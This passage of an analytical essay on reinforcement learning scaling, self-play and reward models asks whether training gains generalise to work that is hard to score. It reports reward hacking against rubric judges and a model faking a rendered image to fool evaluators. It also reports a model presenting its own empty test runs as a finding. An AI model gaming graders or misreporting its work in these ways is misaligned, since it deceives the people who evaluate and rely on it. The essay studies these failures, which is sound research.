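AlphaZero's method was general, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game. Training on verifiable rewards shares some of this limitation. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, it improved at programming but not at every other task.

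To see why, they had Qwen solve 240 questions 16 times each, both before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 solutions to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the original model's solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used a faster binary search.

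Their explanation is that training strengthens the strategies that worked on the practice problems. Performance on another task improves if the task needs the same strategies and worsens if it needs ones that training has suppressed. The same procedure works on mathematics and on code, which gives limited support to the premise that the techniques are general. But a forecaster can't assume that a gain in one subject brings gains in the rest, and developers may have to pay for training in each subject separately.

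### How fast a model improves, and where it stops

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to find out how performance grows with the compute used for reinforcement learning. They fitted the curve

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and *A* is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. *C*_mid is the compute that achieves half the total gain, and *B* describes how steeply the curve rises. Solving for compute gives

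*C*(*R*) = *C*_mid · ((*R* − *R*₀)/(*A* − *R*))^(1/*B*).

With *B* near 2, as in their best recipe, reaching 90% of the gain takes 3 times *C*_mid, and reaching 99% takes about 10 times *C*_mid. The required compute grows without limit as *R* approaches *A*.

Efficiency trends are hard to measure when methods have different ceilings. If two methods have the same ceiling and the same *B*, the compute efficiency gain is the ratio of their *C*_mid values. But if the newer method has a higher ceiling, the older one can't match its best scores with any amount of compute, so the gain at those scores has no finite value. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by keeping more decimal places in the model's final layer, which removed small mismatches between the software that wrote solutions and the software that trained on them. A doubling time can't express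 that improvement at a score of 0.6, which is above the old ceiling.

The training objective, batch size, solution length and model size also affected the ceiling. Several other popular techniques mostly changed how fast the model reached it. Once the best choices were combined, undoing any one of them usually barely changed the ceiling. Allowing solutions of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling, so a short experiment would have favoured the shorter limit. Wu's measurements of KataGo's techniques come from two-day training runs, so they could mislead in a similar way.

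The curves predict well over a modest range. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and performance over the next 50,000 followed it closely. A joint run on mathematics and code also followed its curves. But doubling the compute is a short extrapolation for a forecaster looking several orders of magnitude ahead. Another limitation is that the held-out test problems were of the same kind as the training problems.

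Cheng and colleagues tried a similar extrapolation, to nearly twice the compute, on a wider set of tests. Their predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. They also compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in log compute, which has no ceiling. The two were nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. Beyond that range, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Early data may therefore not show whether a ceiling is near.

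### Whether training adds abilities

How far reinforcement learning can improve a model depends partly on whether it gives the model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. If a model merely learns to get right on the first try what it could already get right once in a thousand, the gains stop when it becomes reliable. In most of the tests by Cheng and colleagues, training raised the share of problems that the model solved on one try but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, however, a planning task at which the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, training raised both shares, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries.

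Researchers can study the question with less compute in chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on human games written as text, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about chess moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if every move was correct. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes strengthened correct moves to which the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

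Shen and colleagues tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on models of up to a billion parameters. The loss after pretraining predicted the puzzle score after reinforcement learning very well, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the highest compute. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text.

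This is direct evidence that a relationship measured in a game can hold outside it. However, it concerns how pretraining and reinforcement learning fit together, and has no bearing on how much methods improve per year. It also means forecasters shouldn't treat the two stages as independent, because better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more productive and the best way to split the budget depends on the budget's size. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

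### One bit per attempt

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord doubts that developers can keep getting large gains this way. One of his arguments, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), is based on how much a model can learn from each token it processes. In pretraining, every token has a right answer, but a well-trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so he estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information.

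A pass-or-fail score reveals at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the expected information is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when *p* is 0.01. The model has to write a whole solution to get it. Ord guesses at 10,000 tokens or more for reasoning problems in the period of o1, and a million for software tasks that take a person an hour or two.

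| Training | Tokens written per score | Information per token, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long software tasks | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits |

Ord lists several reasons for caution. The amounts of information are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. A more detailed score could give partial credit. One bit about whether a solution worked may also be worth more than many bits about the exact wording of a hasty web comment.

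Games weaken the argument further. AlphaGo Zero could evaluate its network about 240,000 times in a game (1,600 playouts for each of some 150 moves) to get one bit of information from the result, compared with 10,000 steps for a reasoning problem. It still became far stronger than any human. But its network was small, its search supplied a training target at every move, and it could play millions of games. A language model working on a million-token task has none of these advantages, so Ord's worry gets more serious as tasks get longer.

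He thinks the shortage of information mainly limits how broadly a system improves. Reinforcement learning can make a system superhuman at a narrow task, such as playing Go or Atari games, whereas pretraining improved models at thousands of tasks nobody had targeted. Cheng and colleagues' uneven results fit this view, although they tested only two models.

### Ten thousand times the training compute

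The other half of Ord's case uses OpenAI's own charts. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) compares how o1's score on AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, rose with two kinds of compute. Giving the model 100 times as much compute per answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so matching the effect of 100 times more compute per answer would require about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

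The 10,000-fold figure is rounded. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, a 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart shows the score rising from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of compute, which implies about 7,400 times for the same rise.

The compute needed to scale reinforcement learning didn't matter at first because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. If it makes up 1% of training compute, a tenfold increase adds less than 10% to the total. Once it equals pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before the gains that required little extra compute ended.

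He then asked how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which used about 100 times more pretraining. Citing Jones and a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, he took 1,000 times more inference to be worth 100 times more training. Doubling the orders of magnitude, from three to six, gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

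Jones's own figure is lower. In Hex, 10 times the training compute replaced about 15 times the search, so 100 times replaces 15², or 225 times. At that rate, the million becomes 225², or about 50,000. If spending on the two stages started out equal, that would still multiply the total training budget about 25,000-fold, so such a jump would remain unaffordable.

There is a bigger difficulty with borrowing from Hex. What Jones called training was itself reinforcement learning, by self-play from random moves. Put on the same scale, the three exchange rates look like this:

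| Kind of training | Increase in compute per answer that is worth ten times the training |
|---|---|
| Self-play in Hex, measured by Jones | 15-fold |
| Pretraining of language models, assumed by Ord | about 32-fold |
| Reinforcement learning of o1 and o3, estimated by Ord | about 3-fold |

Ord estimates that an extra order of magnitude of compute improves language models much less when used for reinforcement learning than when used for inference. If the Hex rate had carried over, the reverse would be true. So on his estimate, the return on training compute in Hex was a bad guide to the return on the most similar kind of training in language models.

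The low information content does not explain the shallow slope by itself either. If a model always learned 10,000 times less per operation from reinforcement learning, its curve on a logarithmic axis would shift to the right but stay just as steep. The curve would flatten only if the model learned less and less per operation as training went on, which could happen if tasks got longer.

### Epoch AI's reply

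Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from February, accepts that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do. It adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference would have let them do before. The gain on those tasks therefore can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference.

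Its main objection is that the 10,000 figure rests on slopes read off a few points in one company's charts. Epoch AI complains that the horizontal axis had no numbers, though Ord found a version of the chart that labels the relative compute. The stronger objection is that a better algorithm can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, their recipe improved more than twice as fast per order of magnitude of compute as GRPO, a widely used older method. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning when it was a tiny part of the budget.

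Doubling the slope would halve the number of orders of magnitude, so Ord's 10,000 would fall to 100. Combined with Jones's rate, it would reduce the millionfold increase to 225-fold. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its slope has doubled, and Khatri and colleagues worked with far less compute than o1 and o3 probably used. But the forecast can't support a confident conclusion in either direction, because changing two uncertain exponents moves it from 1,000,000 to 225.

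Epoch AI also disputes that inference will stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year overall, the same range that Gundlach and colleagues found for benchmark prices. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

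This addresses a somewhat different question from Ord's. The falling price reflects catch-up progress, which helps everyone who can wait. Ord was concerned with what developers have to pay for the next advance, before any of those savings arrive. Epoch AI also notes that the price trend may slow and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle.

Capabilities have kept rising since the exchange. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics version of Epoch's capability index in September 2026, though Claude Fable 5.1 stayed ahead in software engineering. The record doesn't settle the argument, because better algorithms, more pretraining and longer answers could each have contributed.

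### Models that write their own problems

Unlike self-play in Go, a fixed set of mathematics problems eventually stops providing useful practice. Khatri and colleagues trained a model on the same roughly 52,000 problems many times, and its performance levelled off at a higher point when they permanently removed any problem it solved at least 90% of the time.

Researchers have therefore tried to recreate self-play by having a language model write problems for itself. *Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero*, both from 2025, do this without any human-written tasks. In Absolute Zero, a single model poses and solves the problems, while R-Zero trains a separate copy for each role. Agent0 extends the idea to tasks that involve tools. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of this work, identifies stability as the central difficulty.

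These systems typically reward the problem-writer according to how often the solver succeeds, so that problems stay challenging. Some have no human answers, so they have to estimate which answers are correct. *SPADE* (2026) describes one called Self-Questioning Language Models, which estimates the correct answer by majority vote among the solver's answers and favours questions that the solver sometimes, but not always, gets right.

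Early versions soon stopped improving. R-Zero and a similar system, G-Zero, peaked in their second round of training and then got worse, according to *J-Zero* (2026). AlphaZero's loop didn't fail this way, partly because the rules of Go ensure that every game is a valid one, whereas a language model can invent problems that aren't worth solving.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, show how the invented problems go wrong. They used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, so the solver's score was reliable. The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write Lean proofs. For each theorem it had not yet proved, a second copy of the model wrote a related but easier one and earned the reward

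*R* = *R*_solve × *R*_guide.

*R*_solve is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of the solver's eight attempts that succeed, except that it is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30%. *R*_guide comes from a third copy of the model, which rates how relevant and clearly stated the new theorem is.

When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the writer drifted toward long, tangled theorems. Over 80% of them ended in several claims joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the target theorems. The solver could prove many of them, and they earned the writer a good reward, but even with exact scoring, practising on them didn't help as much with the targets. When the writer wasn't given the target theorems either, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

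The full method's fitted ceiling was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, and the full method proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never proved. The guide's contribution was modest. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, and randomly dropping half the data points moved such a ceiling by about 1.1%. The small model also overtook a version with 671 billion parameters, but it had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem by then and the large model had made four, so the comparison is lopsided.

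Filtering problems more strictly may matter more than improving the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that a strict filter on which invented tasks enter training kept self-play stable under every reward they tried, including one that measured only whether the solver agreed with itself. Without the filter, none of these rewards prevented collapse. Giving the problem-writer access to correct answers even sped up the collapse when the solver was still rewarded for agreeing with itself, because the writer then supplied clean tasks on which the solver could quickly settle on consistent answers.

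Later systems have kept improving for longer. *J-Zero* trains a judge alongside the writer and the solver, and its scores were still rising in the tenth round. It gained 9.5 points over the original model on tests with checkable answers and 11.2 points on tests without them, where the results depend entirely on how good the judge is.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to pretraining. One model generates programs for a simple universal computer, and another learns to predict the sequences the programs produce. Training rewards the generator for sequences at the edge of what the learner can predict. Neither model trains on natural data, yet the learner's loss on several natural datasets falls predictably as self-play compute grows. As in Go, only compute limits this kind of practice. To use the result in a forecast, researchers would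 still have to measure how much self-play compute replaces a given amount of human text.

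## Tasks without a clear reward signal

A program can check a proof or run a set of tests in seconds, but it can't tell whether a logo suits a company, whether medical advice is sound, or whether a marketing plan will work. For tasks like these, the last two of the five premises behind applying rates from games may not hold. There may be no correct score that is quick to compute, and a score that is quick to compute may not measure what people care about.

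### Why some work is hard to score

Some tasks have no agreed standard. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on paid freelance projects. They first tried to grade each project against its own list of criteria, but the lists often didn't work, especially for design, because a piece could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

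Other tasks have a standard that only experts can apply. A parent who asks a chatbot about a feverish baby can't reliably tell good advice from bad. A doctor can, but doctors' time is expensive.

The results of some tasks take months to appear. Mazeika and colleagues left out search engine optimization, which means getting a website to appear higher in search results, because evaluators would have had to wait to see whether it succeeded. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects cities are planning. Anyone can read the plan now, but nobody will know the year's earnings until it ends, and they will depend partly on luck.

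A task can also have a convenient score that a system can game. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an architecture project that required realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture that would have impressed an evaluator who looked only at the picture.

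People can judge much of this work directly, but not at the scale that reinforcement learning needs. In the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators judge each project, and each evaluator takes 11.4 minutes on average. Khatri and colleagues describe mathematics training that scores 768 solutions at every step (48 problems with 16 attempts each). Judging one step's solutions in the same way would take about 440 hours of human work. Developers therefore train models on substitutes for human judgment, but models can game any substitute.

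### Reward models learned from human preferences

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. People first compare many pairs of answers. Training then gives each answer a score *r* so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is close to

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with answers in place of players. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of new answers with little compute. But it needs many comparisons, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as an answer's length or formatting.

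Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimize too hard against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

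They used two methods. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method had moved the model's behaviour from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). With the starting score set to zero, the gold score *R* followed

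best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

The constant *α* describes the initial gain, and *β* describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Under best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, for example, the gold score rises to 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, falls to 0.8 at *d* = 4, and reaches zero at *d* = 5. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress even after the answers started getting worse.

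Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-*n* using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

Performance here peaks and then falls, whereas with verifiable rewards it levels off near a ceiling. More efficient training would reach the peak sooner without necessarily raising it. Reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher than best-of-*n*, so the method makes some difference, but larger reward models and more comparisons also raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance. A shortage of good judgments can therefore limit progress even when compute is plentiful.

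The only human input to this test of human preferences was the judgments used to train the gold model. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines theoretically how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data.

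### Model judges and rubrics

A developer can also skip the comparisons and ask a language model to grade each answer from 1 to 10. This is cheap, but the judge has to decide for itself what a good answer contains. A rubric tells it what to look for. For each question, Gunjal and colleagues had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then checked answers against them. In the simplest version, the reward is

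*r* = Σ *w*_j *c*_j / Σ *w*_j,

where *c*_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*_j is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, with 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, whether the answer is correct.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way. In the best version, the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall grade. Compared with a model trained on rubric-free grades, this version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions. The GPQA gain is better evidence because GPQA has fixed answers, whereas GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench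 test.

A second experiment, on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, compared different kinds of help for the judge:

| What the judge received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No reference answer or rubric | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

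A reference answer alone provided nearly two thirds of the largest gain. Models can write rubrics about as well as people can, but they do it better when someone has supplied a good answer, so rubrics get more use out of expert knowledge without replacing it.

### Rising scores and worse answers

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. The biases include favoring answers that are long, contain flattery or make favorable claims about their own quality. Training raises the total score, which may be easier to do by exploiting the biases than by improving the answers.

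Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happened. They trained one set of models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the larger and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. The table shows the share of these criteria that all three rejected.

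| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% later | 63% at first, 75% later |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria in medicine. The figures aren't directly comparable, since mistakes are likely to be concentrated among newly credited criteria. Still, testing the judge on ordinary answers did little to predict how it would perform once a model was training against it. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the end of training.

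A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Even when the stronger judge was used for training, frontier models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while those grading without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the problem to the weighted sum. In its medical experiment, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but the model's score on separate physician-written criteria, which were never used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in text.

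Under a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing the crucial decision by adding easy points elsewhere. In a test that edited the untrained model's answers, naming one more concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% didn't restore their quality, so length alone hadn't caused the decline.

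Grouping the criteria, so that a group counts only if the answer meets all of them, helped. Together with rules that void a group for serious failures, it raised the physicians' score to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0. That is better than ordinary rubric training on both measures, but still well below the untrained model's 54.1 on the first. (The untrained model did well there partly by giving cautious answers that left out most of what the rubric asked for.)

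The result doesn't extend to every subject. When two model judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing and dialogue. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%, so whether training appears to have improved the answers depends on the choice of judge.

Rubric scores can also become uninformative. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that judges gave high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. For 41.2% of the prompts given to one trained model, all eight answers got full marks. When the scores are equal, the model can't learn from them which answer is better, just as it learns nothing from a mathematics problem when every attempt succeeds.

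All of these experiments treat the judgments of stronger models as correct, but those models have biases too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias would shift a judge's whole curve up or down but couldn't make one judge's scores fall while another's rise. A bias that grows as the answers change could still produce that pattern. This is less worrying for Mahmoud and colleagues, whose panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

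### Whether progress is slower

If cheap scoring drives fast progress, tasks without it should improve more slowly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine benchmarks and found a wide range of levels but, in most cases, similar rates:

| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
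| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | measured differently | about 20 months |

Computer use was about two years behind software but was catching up, with the same kind of exponential growth. Self-driving improved much more slowly, and it was the only domain measured outside a benchmark. That fits with real tasks improving more slowly, but one domain is weak evidence, and METR measured it with an entirely different method.

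METR's comparison can't settle the question because, as METR points out, benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to score, so developers can train on similar tasks. METR doesn't know whether AI performance on real work lags benchmark performance by a constant factor or improves at a slower rate. It also notes that management and nursing are two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks barely cover their key skills.

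The Remote Labor Index comes closer to tasks without a clear score. It contains 240 freelance projects that took professionals 28.9 hours on average, including 3D models, animations, floor plans and data analysis. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the original study, their verdicts agreed 94.4% of the time.

| Date | Best agent | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
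|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure was 16.1% when Clark (2026) reported it in *Import AI 464*. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had judged only 218 projects by then because the US government had restricted access to the model. The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

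A rise from 2.5% in 2025 to 41.3% about a year later is hard to reconcile with the view that AI barely improves at work that only people can judge. Much of the rise came from one model, whose predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%.

Some of the improvement may have come from the parts of these projects that a program can check. In 2025, 17.6% of the agents' submissions had corrupted or unusable files and 35.7% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Developers can use automatic checks to fix such faults. Poor quality, which affected 45.6% of submissions, takes professional judgment to assess. The overall success rate doesn't show how much each kind of fault has declined.

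The index also excludes work that involves waiting for a result, dealing with a client or belonging to a team. So it mostly covers tasks that a trained person can judge in about 20 minutes, and provides little evidence about tasks that take months to score.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports less favourable results on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models met 65% of the criteria for human work, but every submission would have needed revision or been rejected. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and worse on those that needed judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length too low, so 22% of its test runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

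Newer models haven't closed the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for employees. These results measure performance at one time, so performance could still be improving quickly. There is therefore stronger evidence that performance on open-ended work lags behind than that it is improving more slowly.

### Why these scores don't give an efficiency rate

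The Remote Labor Index can't show an efficiency gain, because its headline scores describe different levels of performance and don't come with training compute.

The test setup also changed. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, a second agent to criticize its work, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A higher score could therefore come from a better model, better tools or more spending on each attempt. In 2025, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects with one set of tools and 0.8% with another, though the difference is only about two projects.

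Time horizons can't convert the scores into a common measure either. They are based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in the index. Some models couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but took only minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours.

Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure that does hold quality fixed, which they call autoflation. For each project, it takes the cheapest acceptable way of getting the work done, whether by a freelancer or an AI agent, and calculates how far the cost of the whole set has fallen:

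1 − Σ min(human cost, lowest AI cost) / Σ human cost.

If an agent can do a $200 project acceptably for $50, the cost of that project falls by 75%. This figure is useful to economists, but it measures the cost of running a model, not the compute used to train it. The savings that OpenAI advertises are also in running costs. According to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

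None of these studies reports a doubling time for training efficiency at a fixed quality of open-ended work. Researchers could try to measure one by choosing a performance level, such as 15% of the index's projects, and finding how little training compute successive models needed to reach it with the same tools and budget. They would face the same problems that affect the estimates for language models, and they would also have to pay human judges.

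Replacing those judges with a model could distort the trend. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, which had completed 3.3% of projects according to human evaluators. On newer models, the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
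| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models mostly correctly but greatly overstated the pace of improvement. The improvement from the earlier models to Opus 4.8 was 2.5-fold according to people and about sixfold according to the judge. To spot a faked picture, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and current agents are weak at using 3D software.

### Transferable skills or newly checkable tasks

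Models have improved at work that nobody can score automatically, and there are two main explanations. The first is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. A model that learns to plan, notice errors and keep working through a long programming task may use the same skills to prepare a floor plan. The second is that developers keep turning vague tasks into checkable ones and training models on them.

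Some of the evidence for transfer comes from robotics. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator thezvi quotes Anthropic's statement that the model became much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. On RoboDojo, which uses a simulated robot with two arms, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. But a simulator can check whether a robot has succeeded, so this is evidence of transfer to new tasks rather than to tasks without a score.

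The Remote Labor Index is better evidence because it covers a wide range of projects, and developers are unlikely to have written a separate test for every kind of freelance work. However, Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2's skill in 3D design and animation, which are in the index, and may have trained the model for them. Cheng and colleagues' experiments also give a reason not to assume broad transfer, because training on mathematics made their models worse at some other tasks.

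There is more direct evidence that developers are making vague tasks checkable. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes using rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no verifiable reward, including open-ended questions. IBTimes UK describes a legal benchmark that gives a model a detailed brief and several documents, and passes the work only if it meets every requirement. One serious factual error, such as an invented citation, means a score of zero. A model can't offset that error with easy points elsewhere, so the test avoids one fault of a weighted sum.

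The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If skills carry over, efficiency gains in mathematics and code should bring some improvement in other work without anyone targeting it. If progress depends on making tasks checkable, it will come one field at a time, as developers pay experts to write good answers or grading criteria, and measures of training compute don't include that labour. Both probably happen, but the second better explains why Epoch AI found models stronger on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgment.

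Making a task checkable can also change what improves. Grace warned in 2013 that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones. She gave the example of voice recognition, whose accuracy in particular conditions is much easier to measure than the share of people's intended uses for which it works well. She therefore expected progress on well-defined measures to overstate the progress that matters. The result of the medical experiment was worse than she warned, since the easily measured score rose while the physicians' score fell.

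Users may already notice the difference. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when it isn't what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is the kind of fault we would expect from training against a model judge.

Neither explanation applies well to tasks whose results take months to arrive. A developer could train a model to write business plans that a judge rates as promising, but would have to wait for the businesses' earnings to find out whether the judge was right.

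## How forecasts turn efficiency into capability

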